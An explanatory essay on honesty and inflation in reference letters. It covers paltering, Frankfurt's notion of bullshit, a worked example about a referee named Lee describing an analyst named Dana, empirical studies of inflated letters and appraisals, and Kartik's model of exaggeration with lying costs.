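Paltering is using true statements to create a false impression. *Paltering* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2007) suggests that harmful paltering, when discovered, should be punished at least as severely as lying, because it is so hard to detect and deter. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies how people use and judge paltering in negotiations.

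In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Half of the participants could either admit the problems or lie that there had never been any. The rest could either admit them or palter, misleading the buyer by truthfully saying that the car had started easily in freezing weather the week before. A sale earned a one-dollar bonus, and the researchers told participants that they had an 80% chance of making one if they lied, 60% if they paltered and 30% if they told the truth. Although paltering was less likely to earn the bonus than lying, 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie.

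In another experiment, 80 students each negotiated face to face to sell some land to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The buyer planned a commercial development, which made the land worth much more. When the student asked about the plan, the buyer either told the truth, lied, or said truthfully that their firm had only ever developed residential property. The students then wrote down the lowest price they would accept. After learning the real plan, they rated the buyer's honesty.

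| What the buyer did | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept | Honesty rating afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Paltered | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lied | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

Paltering deceived the sellers about as well as lying did, and the sellers resented it about as much. The differences were not statistically significant.

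People who palter judge themselves more kindly than the people they mislead do. In a further study of 258 people, those who imagined having paltered about a car rated their own ethics at 3.4 out of 7, while those who imagined buying the car rated the seller at 2.5. In an online negotiation, the researchers told some buyers to answer honestly, and 20% of them paltered anyway, which suggests that some people consider paltering honest. Lee may feel a letter is fair because every sentence in it is true, but these results suggest the hiring manager would often disagree if she knew the facts.

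It also matters whether the person being misled asked a direct question. In the last experiment, 255 people imagined paltering about a car's engine, and they rated themselves as less ethical if the buyer had asked about the engine directly (2.7) than if the buyer had not (3.4). It is ethically worse for a referee to dodge the question "Has the candidate ever received a warning?" than to say nothing about warnings in an open-ended letter.

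One pilot study warrants more caution. In it, 52% of 184 executives said that they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said that they lied in at least some. Other researchers have accused Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, of falsifying data in separate work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors say that she was involved in collecting data for this pilot but not for any of the paper's other studies. The fourth did not know.

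The experiments all concern bargaining, and the researchers always revealed the deception. A hiring manager may never find out what a referee left unsaid, so a referee who misleads with true statements has less reason to worry about their reputation than these negotiators did.

### Praise written without regard to the truth

Some praise is written without trying to convey either a truth or a falsehood, and may be what Frankfurt (2005) calls bullshit in *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of what he thinks is true to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter picks whatever words suit his purpose and conceals that he doesn't care whether they are true. His words may well be true, so one can't identify bullshit by checking for false statements.

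Frankfurt's example of humbug, a close relative of bullshit, is a Fourth of July orator who talks bombastically about his "great and blessed country". The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot and isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history. Similarly, someone who calls a retiring colleague "a true visionary" may mostly want to seem generous.

The sentence "Dana is a dedicated professional with an exceptional commitment to excellence" may be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, meaning that the writer doesn't care whether it is accurate. One test is whether the writer would have written something else if Dana had been worse at her job. If the analyst who ranked twelfth would have got the same sentence, the hiring manager learns nothing about Dana from it, although it looks like part of an assessment. But a manager who has thought carefully about Dana's work might simply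 write in clichés, so readers can't tell from the wording alone whether generic superlatives are bullshit.

Frankfurt thinks bullshit is unavoidable when people have to talk about things they don't know enough about. A model that has one fact about Dana and a page to fill is in a similar position, whether or not it makes sense to say it cares about truth. Polishing the prose doesn't fix this, since Frankfurt finds some of the purest bullshit in advertising and public relations, where skilled people work hard to get every word right.

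The occasion matters too. Frankfurt contrasts bullshit with a "bull session", in which friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex, and everyone understands that nobody is committed to what they say. A wedding toast is a little like this, because the guests don't think the best man has established that the groom is "the kindest man alive". Lee's letter is different because Lee presents it as a manager's considered opinion.

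Frankfurt calls bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies, while Webber thinks it deserves less condemnation than lying but more than misleading. They may both be right, since Frankfurt mainly worries about what bullshit does to a person's habits. In a single recommendation letter, "exceptional commitment to excellence" probably does less harm than an invented story about an angry client, because it gives the hiring manager so little to rely on. But a manager who sends dozens of letters full of such phrases may stop asking what they think of the people they recommend.

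### When "outstanding" is false

"Dana is an outstanding analyst" is harder to judge true or false than "Dana led the migration". The forum post *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* raises a similar problem about answering "Fine" when someone asks how you are. Even if "fine" means "acceptable", we still need to know by what standard.

Perhaps "outstanding" reports Lee's attitude, so that the sentence means "I think very highly of Dana's work." It is then false if Lee privately thinks she is only adequate. A model can't check this, but it can ask Lee. But the hiring manager wants to know about Dana, not only how Lee feels about her work. And if another manager replied that Dana was *not* outstanding, the two would seem to disagree about her, whereas on this reading they would only be describing their own opinions.

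"Outstanding" could instead imply a ranking. Dana came fourth out of twelve, which puts her in the top third of her team. The sentence is true if an outstanding analyst only has to be in the top third, but false if she has to be in the top tenth, because only the best of the twelve would qualify. The comparison group also matters, since the fourth-best member of an exceptionally strong team could be among the best 5% of analysts anywhere. A reference form can remove most of this vagueness by defining "outstanding" as, for example, the top 5% of the people Lee has managed. If Lee ticks that box, he makes a claim that someone could check.

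Or the word might express only warmth, like "warmest regards" at the end of a letter. Then it can't be false, but it also can't give the hiring manager any reason to hire Dana. Lee can't consistently use the word to influence the manager's decision and later claim that it had no content. The law calls vague praise of this kind puffery, a category that applies mostly to advertising.

A related defence is that praise is often hyperbole. Saul's definition of lying excludes people who are using hyperbole, and Grice treats hyperbole as openly saying something that nobody will take literally. The defence works only if the audience can recognise the exaggeration. Everyone recognises it when a daughter calls her father "the best dad in the world" at his funeral. But when Lee calls Dana "the best analyst I have managed", the hiring manager can't tell that Lee is exaggerating, because one of Lee's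 analysts must be the best and it could easily be Dana.

For a reference letter, the ranking reading of "outstanding" seems closest to how a reader would use the word, though the threshold is vague. Calling the twelfth-place analyst outstanding would be false on almost any threshold. Dana is a borderline case, and a great deal depends on whether Lee sincerely thinks the description is true.

### Eight sentences about Dana

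The table applies the six categories to sentences that a model might put in Dana's letter.

| Sentence | What Lee's record shows | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| "She led a migration that cut reporting time from three days to one." | Exactly this | Fair selection |
| "She is one of my stronger analysts." | Fourth of twelve | Fair selection |
| "She has delivered 41 projects on time." | 41 out of 50 | False implicature |
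| "Her documentation is up to date." | One warning for missing documentation, no repeat | False implicature |
| "She is an outstanding analyst." | Fourth of twelve | Borderline; an exaggerated evaluation if Lee doesn't believe it |
| "She mentored two junior colleagues." | Nothing about mentoring | Invented detail |
| "She has never missed a deadline." | Nine late projects | False factual claim |
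| "She is the best analyst I have managed." | Three current analysts rank higher | Exaggerated evaluation, and false if the ranking is right |

The sentence about 41 projects is a palter, a true statement used to mislead. Without the total, the hiring manager will probably assume that Dana is rarely late. Lee could correct this by adding "of 50", and the manager could then ask how difficult the projects were.

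The sentence about documentation resembles an answer Bill Clinton gave in a 1998 television interview, which Rogers and colleagues quote at the start of their paper. He said of Monica Lewinsky that "there is not a sexual relationship", which was true in the present tense because the relationship had ended months earlier. Dana's documentation may be in perfect order today, but if Lee mentions it only to reassure the hiring manager, the manager will conclude that it has never been a problem.

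"The best analyst I have managed" is the only one of the eight that Lee might try to defend as a sincere opinion despite the record. The ranking may cover a single year, or count things Lee thinks unimportant. If Lee rates Dana above the three analysts ranked ahead of her, the sentence is not a lie, but a model that has seen only the ranking has no reason to assume that Lee does.

None of the eight sentences illustrates a material omission, because an omission can only be judged from the whole letter. Lee could send a letter containing only two of the sentences, the one about the migration and the one with "one of my stronger analysts". Both are true and neither is exaggerated, so the letter's honesty depends on what Lee left out.

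### The same warning in two jobs

Everyone chooses which facts to mention. According to the forum post on not lying, even people who say only true things tend to pick the ones that make them look good. Since an honest referee must also select, the standard for honesty has to depend on how the selection affects the reader's decision.

Suppose Dana had applied to a small company that wanted someone to build quick chart prototypes, and another employee there handled all the documentation. If the hiring manager heard about the warning a year later, she probably wouldn't care that the letter had left it out. The omission would be harmless, and the short letter would be a fair selection of Dana's strengths.

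Dana is actually applying for a job in regulatory reporting, where missing documentation may leave the company unable to show a regulator how it arrived at a figure. A hiring manager who learned of the warning after appointing Dana could reasonably feel that Lee had kept something important from her. The omission is now material, although the letter hasn't changed. The nine late projects might matter too, since regulators set deadlines.

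Lee can't know whether the warning would change the decision, because that depends partly on the other applicants. Lee can instead ask whether a careful person choosing someone for this job would want to know about it. Lee may still object that readers overreact to a single corrected lapse. This is a good objection if the lapse happened years ago and Dana has documented dozens of projects properly since then, because the warning is no longer strong evidence of how she works. If the lapse happened last spring, the risk of overreaction is a better reason to explain it than to hide it.

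Other claims in a letter can also make an omission worse. If Lee calls Dana "meticulous" in the letter to the chart-making company, the warning becomes relevant there too, because it is evidence against a claim Lee chose to make.

The same standard applies to one-sided criticism. A memo arguing for Dana's dismissal could contain only true sentences and still mislead whoever makes the decision, if it listed the warning and the nine late projects but left out the migration, the strongest fact in her favour.

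Even a model that has Dana's whole record often can't apply this standard. If Lee asks for "a reference for Dana" without naming the job she has applied for, the model can't determine whether leaving out the warning would be fair.

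## Evidence of inflation in reference letters and appraisals

If other managers call nearly everyone "outstanding", a hiring manager learns little from the word in Dana's letter, even if Lee means it. Many people who read references complain that this already happens. The complaint is hard to check, because a very favourable letter may describe a very good candidate.

Inflation means exaggerated evaluation, which can be deliberate or sincere. A teacher who ticks "top 10%" for a student she privately ranks in the middle of the class is inflating deliberately, while one who has convinced himself, on thin evidence, that all his students are exceptional is inflating sincerely. Both give readers an exaggerated picture, but only the first teacher is being insincere.

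### How researchers can measure it

Researchers usually can't see what a writer privately thinks, so they mostly look for inflation indirectly, for example by tracking praise over time. In *Evaluation and the Academy*, Rosovsky and Hartley define grade inflation as a rise in grades over a long period without a matching rise in achievement. In one set of American surveys they cite, grades of A-minus or higher grew from 7% in the late 1960s to 26% in 1993. Over roughly the same years, average scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, fell by 5%. Without the test scores, the rise in grades could mean that students had improved. People who study old reference letters seldom have a separate measure of achievement like this.

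Grades also can't go higher than an A. Once most are near the top, they can't rise much further, so a flat trend may only mean that the inflation happened earlier.

Researchers can also count how many people get the top rating. This works best when a form defines its categories. Only a tenth of any group can be in its top 10%. If writers put 40% of people there, they may be inflating their ratings, or the people who get letters may be better than the group the writers are comparing them with.

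Researchers come closest to measuring insincerity when they compare people's private judgments with the ones they disclose. They can ask letter writers anonymously whether they exaggerate, or check whether managers rate people differently when the ratings affect pay. Neither method detects a writer who sincerely thinks too highly of everyone.

Finally, researchers can check whether people with stronger letters do better later. This tests whether letters carry information, not whether they are inflated. If every writer exaggerated by the same amount, the best candidates would still have the best letters, and the letters would predict success just as well. Letters from honest writers would predict nothing if the writers were bad judges.

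### Letters since the 1930s

In *Some Historical Perspectives on Reference Inflation*, written for the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), the historian Peter Stearns says that American letters of reference were once much franker. He takes some examples from two graduate theses of the mid-1930s. One referee wrote of a teacher, "His pupils are fairly well interested in their work, but never excel." Another asked the reader to destroy the letter afterwards.

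Stearns dates the change to the 1960s. In 1966 the psychologist George Siskind studied references for medical interns and found that only 6% contained any specific criticism and 87% were resoundingly positive. In 1988 two other psychologists writing about interns asked "Where are the other 90%?" because letters seemed to place everyone in the top tenth. Stearns also cites a study in which only 7% of references for college applicants rated the applicant as average or below.

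These figures can't be compared directly over time. The examples from the 1930s are a few vivid sentences, Siskind's letters were about medical interns, and the 7% is for college applicants. School and college letters also changed in content. Stearns says most of them emphasised moral qualities and social background before the 1950s and had turned to intellectual achievement by the 1960s. Some of the candour that disappeared was gossip, such as a remark that people had questioned a woman's "deportment".

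Stearns calls the 7% figure a statistical improbability, but whether it is one depends on the comparison group. If writers compare applicants with everyone in their school, and the weaker pupils don't apply to college, most applicants really are above average. Seven percent still seems low, but how low depends on which group the writers had in mind.

To explain what he found, Siskind suggested that the writers may have wanted to see angels and so wrote about them, may not have cared what they saw and only wanted to write about angels, or may have wanted to deceive. These explanations correspond closely to sincere inflation, Frankfurt's bullshit and lying. His counts can't distinguish between them or rule out a fourth, that people who had got through medical school were mostly good.

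### Standardized letters in medicine

Medicine has better numbers because several specialties have replaced free-form letters with forms. Emergency medicine was the first to do so, in 1995, according to *A 30-year History of the Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation* (Hegarty, Hegarty and colleagues, 2025). Medical students in the United States submit these letters when they apply for a residency, the period of specialist training after medical school. Writers use the form to rank each student against peers, among other things. It was originally called a "letter of recommendation", but its designers renamed it a "letter of evaluation" in 2012 because its purpose was not necessarily to recommend anyone.

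*Characterization of the Council of Emergency Medicine Residency Directors' standardized letter* (Love, DeIorio and colleagues, 2013) examined 602 of these letters, written for randomly selected applicants to three residency programmes. During the pandemic, students could also submit standardized letters from doctors in other specialties, and *An Evaluation of Non-Uniform Grade Distribution* (Gowman, Dazzo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 270 of those. *How Prominent Are Gender Bias, Racial Bias, and Score Inflation* (Burkhart, Lavu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of letters for orthopaedic surgery, two of which counted the candidates in the top 10%.

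| Study | Share in the highest category | Share rated highly overall |
|---|---|---|
| Love and colleagues, emergency medicine | 40% in the top 10% | 83% above their peers |
| Burkhart and colleagues, orthopaedic surgery | 36% and 42% in the top 10% | More than 87% in the top third |
| Gowman and colleagues, letters from other specialties | Over 60% | 95% in the top two categories |

Burkhart and colleagues go a little too far in calling the orthopaedic shares mathematically impossible. Suppose 25 students in a class of 100 apply for a specialty, including all ten of the best. If referees compare applicants with the whole class, they can honestly write "top 10%" in 40% of their letters. But orthopaedic referees compare candidates with other *applicants*, so this explanation can account for much less of the excess. Honest referees could still produce some excess, mostly because students choose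 the referees who rate them highest.

A larger study shows that leniency varies between institutions. In *Hawks and doves in standardized letters of evaluation*, Shappell, Hegarty and colleagues (2024) analysed 20,407 emergency medicine letters from 2016 to 2021. The form came with guidelines on how many students should fall into each category. Depending on the year, between 35% and 50% of institutions gave a neutral spread of ratings, and most of the others were "doves", which rate generously. Most institutions also underused the lowest category. A particular dove may have had unusually good students that year, but differences between students probably don't explain the whole pattern, because they should have produced about as many strict "hawks" as doves, and there were far fewer hawks.

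In 2022 the designers changed the form again, so that some questions ask whether a student meets a standard instead of how the student compares with others. This makes a high rating harder to interpret. For *Variability in Standardized Letters of Evaluation* (2026), Gore, Hegarty and colleagues collected 3,687 of the new letters. Writers at hospitals with residency programmes judged 74% of students "fully entrustable" to take a patient's history and carry out an examination. That isn't evidence of inflation, because any number of students can meet a fixed standard. However, the same writers gave the lowest rating for work ethic to four out of 3,526 students and called 49.5% "exceptional", which suggests inflation because half of a group is unlikely to be exceptional.

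Writers at hospitals without residency programmes were even more generous, and called 71% of their students exceptional for work ethic. They wrote only 161 of the letters, and the researchers didn't match the two groups of students, so the difference may partly reflect which students trained at which hospitals.

### What the writers admit

In 2012 Hegarty, Lane and colleagues, in *Council of Emergency Medicine Residency Directors Standardized Letter of Recommendation Writers' Questionnaire*, asked emergency medicine doctors who write recommendation letters whether they ever inflated a score to avoid hurting an applicant's chances. Of the 271 who answered, 40% said never, and about 60% admitted doing so rarely (36%), sometimes (21%) or frequently (3%).

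This is direct evidence of a gap between what writers think and what they disclose, but it suggests the gap is fairly small, since three quarters of the writers said they rarely or never inflated. A small gap is hard to reconcile with letters that put 40% of applicants in the top tenth. Only 46% of the people contacted responded, and some of them may have been too embarrassed to admit how often they inflated.

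Sincere inflation could also explain much of the difference. A doctor who sees a handful of students a year may have little idea where the top tenth begins. Two thirds of the writers had taught themselves to fill in the form, and fewer than two in five had read the guidelines in the past year. Many of them wrote "grade inflation" in the survey's comments, which suggests they thought the problem was real but that other writers were mostly responsible.

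The survey also asked about a space on the form for one key comment from a student's evaluations. The most common practice, which 44% of respondents followed, was to insert a random positive comment. Such a comment could accurately report what a colleague wrote and still mislead readers, as paltering does, if they take it to be the most informative remark in the student's file.

### Who asks for letters, and who agrees to write them

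Even a large collection of letters without any criticism might contain no inflation. Applicants ask people who like them, and as NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) points out, many people decline if they could only write a weak letter. Stearns adds that better students are particularly likely to seek recommendations.

If only the four best of Lee's twelve analysts ask for a reference, Lee can write four warm letters that are all accurate. A researcher who collected the letters would find only praise. The same would happen if all twelve asked and Lee turned down the other eight.

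Some of the most striking statistics about letters are therefore weaker evidence of inflation than they seem. An article in The Conversation, by a member of a research team at Cornell University and the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory, describes a study of 763 letters for residency applicants, none of which advised against the applicant. We would expect this if writers exaggerate, but also if doctors with serious doubts about a student refuse to write.

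Selection explains the other findings much less well. It could explain why writers who compare applicants with each other put about 40% of them in the top tenth only if most applicants have found a referee with an unusually high opinion of them. And it can't explain why 60% of writers in a survey say they have inflated scores.

### Whether letters still predict anything

If nearly all reference letters are favourable, they might be useless. In 2014 Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones observed in *A Meta‐analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* that researchers knew little about what letters predict, considering how widely institutions use them.

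A letter can't predict much unless it is reliable, which means in part that different readers draw similar conclusions from it. Standardized letters do fairly well on this measure. According to Hegarty and colleagues' history, readers of the emergency medicine form agree with each other more than readers of narrative letters do, and several recent studies found a high degree of consensus about how competitive an applicant is. Pianello, Abouezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Program Directors of Anesthesiology Residency Programs Interpret Narrative Letters of Recommendation*, found that directors understood "outstanding" and "excellent" letters as their writers intended more often than "acceptable" or "problematic" ones, which may be the letters that matter most. The sample was small, but the result makes sense if writers phrase criticism so politely that readers miss it.

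Agreement between readers doesn't show that they are right about the applicant. The few published studies linking the emergency medicine letters to later performance have been small. Larger national data, presented at a conference in 2025, showed a clear association between the strength of the letters and residents' performance, including whether they completed their training.

The best evidence from outside medicine comes from economics. In *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) studied 6,320 applications to a leading PhD programme between 2013 and 2019. Every applicant had at least three referees, each of whom wrote a letter and gave four ratings on a five-point scale. The researchers calculated a subjective score from the ratings and features of the letters, and an objective score from the applicant's results on the Graduate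 Record Examination (GRE), a standardized test.

The subjective score mattered more for admission to a top-ten programme. The researchers also checked which applicants from 2013 to 2015 had become assistant professors at top-ten departments five or six years later. Both scores were associated with getting such a job, but only the subjective score still was after the researchers adjusted for the rank of each person's PhD programme. Without that adjustment, a glowing letter could seem to predict success merely because it got someone into a better programme.

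Bai and colleagues describe the subjective score as very noisy because referees often disagreed about the same applicant. A single letter can therefore be a poor guide even if letters are informative on average. They also found that an undergraduate degree from one of a few elite universities had a larger effect than either score.

A similar study looks at the next stage of an economist's career. Slonimczyk (2024), in *This Candidate is [MASK]*, a preliminary draft, uses confidential letters for 603 new economists who applied to a department in Russia between 2013 and 2021. To measure the strength of each letter, he added a sentence to the end that began "In summary, this job market candidate is" and finished with a blank, then used a language model to estimate how likely various words were to fill it. A letter's score was the probability of positive words such as "brilliant" minus the probability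 of negative ones. His negative words include "average" and "ordinary" alongside "terrible" and "awful", which suggests that readers of references expect stronger praise.

Nearly all of the letters were positive, but some were much more positive than others. A candidate whose average score was 0.1 higher was about five percentage points more likely to get a permanent research position. Letters 1,000 words longer were associated with a 17-point higher chance of such a position and a 28-point higher chance of one at a highly ranked institution. Older methods, which count favourable and unfavourable words without regard to context, predicted nothing, which suggests that superlatives alone do not distinguish a strong letter.

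This result is weaker evidence about whether letters are accurate than Bai and colleagues' result. The employers in Slonimczyk's study had read letters for the people they hired, so his findings might mean only that letters persuade employers. He also notes that strong candidates probably interview well, which would make the letters look more influential than they are.

Slonimczyk found no significant trend in the tone of letters over the period. This counts against the idea that inflation always gets worse, at least in this field over eight years, although the tone of letters already near the ceiling couldn't have risen much. The average length of the letters did grow, from about 850 words in 2013 to about 1,200 in 2021. Longer letters are associated with better jobs, so referees may have started to compete on length instead of tone. A long letter can be honest, but a writer who needs to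 fill three pages will be more tempted to pad them.

The article in The Conversation gives another reason to think that letters still distinguish between candidates. Of the 2,206 academic letters that the Cornell and Fermilab team examined, only 1–2% fell below the range from good to excellent. But only 20–25% used the strongest terms, such as "unparalleled", "rising star" or "one of the best I have worked with". The rest used words like "hard-working" and "careful". The article therefore advises anyone looking for the very best candidate to ignore the letters' general warmth and look for the strongest terms.

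This is evidence against *complete* inflation, in which everyone gets the same superlatives. It doesn't show that the superlatives are accurate, and one in four is a large share of people to call rising stars. It also means that modest praise can hurt the person it describes. The article's author thinks that many applicants whom letters now call "good" would once have been called "fair" or lower. This impression comes from 42 years of reading letters, not from measurement, but a reader who shares it will think less of Dana if Lee truthfully calls her a good analyst.

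### How readers respond to stronger praise

Nicklin and Roch (2008), in *Biases influencing recommendation letter contents*, tested whether readers who know about inflation ignore superlatives. The 244 participants evaluated a job applicant whose résumé was always the same but whose letter was either inflated, with words like "excellent" and "the best", or more restrained. The researchers had checked in advance that people saw the two kinds of letter differently. Some participants also saw a photograph of the applicant, who was either a man or a woman and either attractive or unattractive.

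Participants who read the inflated letter thought the applicant was more worth hiring and more likely to succeed. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, attractive men did not benefit most from inflated letters. Only attractive women stood out, doing better than others when the letter was restrained.

The applicant was fictional, so there was no true level of merit for the letter to exaggerate. The experiment shows only that stronger wording raises readers' opinions when they have no other reason to prefer one candidate. Participants also read one letter each, or at least did not have to compare many applications, and had nothing to lose by choosing badly. An experienced hiring manager may be harder to impress.

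Real employers respond to references too. Slonimczyk describes a South African study in which researchers attached a reference letter to some of each job seeker's applications but not to others. Applicants were about 60% more likely to get a response with a letter. He also describes a field experiment on an online marketplace for short-term jobs, where workers given the chance to do a data-entry task got more work over the next two months than those who were not. Detailed, positive public feedback improved their prospects further. Both studies show that a few favourable words from a stranger can help someone get work, though neither compares honest praise with exaggerated praise.

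### Staff appraisals

Appraisals allow a cleaner test for inflation than letters, because managers write them for several purposes. A company may use an appraisal to decide on pay and promotion, or only to help the employee improve, and researchers sometimes collect ratings that the company will never see. If an employee's ratings are higher when they affect her salary, the difference can't be due to the quality of her work, which is the same either way, or to the selection of friendly referees.

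*Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 studies that varied the purpose of the ratings in this way, with a total sample of 57,775. About half of the earlier studies had found more generous ratings when pay or promotion was at stake, and the rest had not. Across the combined studies, ratings for these administrative purposes were higher by a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average.

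If ratings follow a bell curve, an employee whose rating would be exactly average on a research form would get an administrative rating higher than about 63% of the research ratings. That could be enough to move someone up a category, but it wouldn't make a poor employee look excellent.

The difference was larger when practising managers rated their real subordinates, and larger in workplaces than in laboratories. Some of the studies used students who rated people they would never meet again, so the average probably understates the difference in ordinary companies. The average of a third of a standard deviation also measures only the extra generosity that comes from the administrative purpose. If managers are too generous on research forms as well, these studies can't detect it.

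Inflation may make appraisals less informative as well as higher. Jawahar and Williams cite an analysis in which job interview scores correlated at 0.47 with performance ratings collected for research, but at 0.36 with administrative ones. We would expect this if administrative ratings depend more on things other than performance. A similar analysis of ability tests found the opposite, with correlations of 0.57 for research ratings and 0.83 for administrative ones, but the administrative figure came from only ten small studies, and its authors attributed the result to chance.

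These findings also affect how much a model can rely on a record. Suppose Lee pastes in Dana's last appraisal, which says that she "consistently exceeds expectations", and asks for a letter based on it. If Lee wrote the appraisal to get her a raise, the phrase may already be exaggerated. The model could match the letter to the record and still pass the exaggeration on to the hiring manager, who wouldn't know that Lee had been arguing for a raise. Her 41 on-time projects are safer evidence because they don't depend on why Lee wrote the appraisal.

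### Why people inflate

Inflation seems to happen mainly because candour can hurt the writer while other people benefit from it. If Lee mentions Dana's warning, Dana may not get the job and may blame Lee, who has to go on working with her. The hiring manager gains useful information but will probably never meet Lee, and the better applicant who gets the job instead won't know that Lee did anything.

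Candor is riskier for writers when the subject can read what they wrote. Rosovsky and Hartley report that many academics have had their letters leaked to candidates, and that some say candidates harassed them afterwards. A 1974 law gave American students the right to see their recommendations unless they waive it, and Stearns says that letters have been more candid when students waive it. But he argues that the law can only have added to an existing trend, since praise had already become more lavish before 1974. He makes the same argument about the fear of lawsuits, which became common after inflation was well under way.

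The subject of an appraisal nearly always sees the text. Jawahar and Williams list several reasons managers inflate ratings: to avoid giving bad news, to get their staff a raise, or to motivate someone who is doing poorly. Managers also use ratings to reward people they like and encourage loyalty. Some deflate ratings to punish rebellious employees, so private motives can distort an appraisal in either direction.

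Writers may also benefit from their subject's success. Professors want their students to get into good programmes, partly because it reflects well on their department. Stearns thinks teachers' idea of their role also changed, from judges who sort students to mentors who encourage them. This is plausible but hard to test, and he reaches it largely by showing that the timing of more specific explanations, such as lawsuits and the growth of student evaluations, doesn't fit.

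Once enough people inflate their letters, others feel they have to do the same. Rosovsky and Hartley quote a professor who compared this to an arms race, in which one university has to match the adjectives another uses. Stearns quotes a college official who says readers can take anything less than a superlative and entirely supportive letter as a warning about the student. A referee who dislikes exaggeration may therefore exaggerate to be fair to her own students. Rosovsky and Hartley conclude that the system is more to blame than individual teachers' lack of courage.

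Referees with a reputation to protect seem to be more careful. In Bai and colleagues' data, referees who wrote for several applicants gave the highest marks less often, and their ratings followed applicants' test scores more closely. Admissions committees also gave their opinions more weight. In emergency medicine, people and groups who write few letters likewise give higher ratings on average. A referee who sends letters to the same readers every year has a reason not to call everyone the best. But people who write many letters have also seen more students, so they may be better judges of who is unusual.

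Some inflation is probably careless. Hegarty and colleagues report in their history that ratings became less lenient when the designers of the emergency medicine form set every answer to the middle of the scale by default and added a pop-up message for extreme scores. A writer determined to deceive could have changed the default and dismissed the message, so these changes presumably worked on people who had been ticking the top box out of habit.

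The same history suggests that writers may overestimate how much candour harms applicants. In one study, applicants with lower ratings were more likely to end up without a residency, but many still got one. Another found that following the form's rating standards seemed unlikely to keep applicants from getting one. These results come from a specialty where readers share a rating scale and can see when a writer uses all of it. Lee has no such scale, and the hiring manager has no other letters from Lee to compare with Dana's.

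## Whether expected exaggeration excuses exaggeration

Lee might say that a glowing letter deceives nobody, since everyone knows what references are like. This is an argument from convention:

1. Readers expect referees to exaggerate.
2. They discount the praise to allow for this.
3. So the exaggeration deceives nobody.
4. So an inflated letter is honest in its setting.

Some untruths are harmless because everyone understands them. People used to end letters to strangers with "your obedient servant", and nobody took it literally. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant raised the harder case of an author who wants to know what you think of his work, and left open whether you may mislead him. A contributor to AskPhilosophers finds this significant, because Kant would have said so if he had been sure that you must not. But Kant was asking about untruths told *only* out of politeness, and the contributor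 points out that this doesn't cover a speaker who also hopes to gain something. Lee's letter isn't just a courtesy, because Lee wants it to win Dana a job that other people want too.

Experienced readers do expect exaggeration. In Leiter Reports' *Inflated Letters of Recommendation*, a discussion on a philosophy blog, Alastair Norcross said that letters had seemed inflated for as long as he had been reading them. But the participants discounted letters very differently. Gabriele Contessa gave almost no weight to positive letters, however positive. Mike Otsuka thought he could still tell from a set of letters from a good department how its staff ranked their students, once he had allowed for the supervisor's bias. Employers of economists may not make even that allowance, since Slonimczyk found that supervisors' letters seemed to matter as much as other referees'. If Lee calls Dana "outstanding"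 and expects the hiring manager to discount the praise, Lee doesn't know how much the manager will discount it.

### When readers discount correctly

Suppose, though, that readers always discount by the right amount. Kartik (2008) models this case in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. A sender privately knows how good something is, on a scale with a top and a bottom, and wants a receiver to think it is better than it is. The sender makes a claim about it, but misstating the truth has a downside for the sender, which could be the risk of getting caught, the work of making up evidence, or simply a dislike of lying. Each further step from the truth adds more to that downside than the last.

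To put illustrative numbers into Kartik's main example, suppose candidates are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each referee wants the reader to place his candidate ten points too high. His loss is the square of the distance between her placement and that target, plus the square of the distance between his claim and the truth. In the solution, referees add about ten points over most of the scale. A referee whose candidate is a 50 claims 60, and the reader subtracts ten and correctly arrives at 50. If he truthfully claimed 50, she would still subtract ten and place the candidate at 40.

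The referee therefore gains nothing by exaggerating, but he would lose by stopping. Kartik compares this to workers who get an education they don't need because employers would think less of them without it.

The arrangement stops working near the top of the scale, because no referee can claim more than 100. Every referee whose candidate is above about 86 claims 100, so the reader can only treat each of these candidates as average for the group, about 93. Kartik proves that some crowding at the top happens however strong the deterrent to lying is. When the deterrent is very weak, nearly every referee makes the highest claim.

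This gives the argument from convention some support. *Lying and Deception in Games*, by the economist Sobel (2019), distinguishes lying from deceiving. By its definitions, the referee lies if he says something he believes is false, given the accepted meaning of the words, and deceives if he leaves the reader with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. The referee who reports a 50 as a 60 therefore lies without deceiving. Philosophers who think lying requires an intent to deceive wouldn't call it a lie. So if readers could always correct an exaggeration precisely, the case against it would be weak.

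### What readers lose when the top category fills up

Readers who correctly discount exaggerated letters can still learn less than they would have from honest ones. Suppose that 25% of candidates are strong, 50% are middling and 25% are weak, and that honest referees call them "outstanding", "good" and "adequate" respectively. We can measure the information in a report in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. A report with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so rarer reports are more informative. "Outstanding" and "adequate" each have a probability of one quarter and carry two bits, while "good" has a probability of one half and carries one. Honest letters therefore carry an average of 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

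Now suppose that referees call both strong and middling candidates "outstanding", and weak ones "good". "Outstanding" appears in three quarters of letters and carries about 0.415 bits, while "good" appears in the rest and carries 2 bits. The average is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits per letter, so the reader has lost nearly half of the information.

Referees could instead have moved every group up by one word, which would have cost the reader nothing.

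| Convention | Strong | Middling | Weak | Average information | Chance that an "outstanding" candidate is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | "outstanding" | "good" | "adequate" | 1.5 bits | 100% |
| Crowded | "outstanding" | "outstanding" | "good" | 0.81 bits | 33% |
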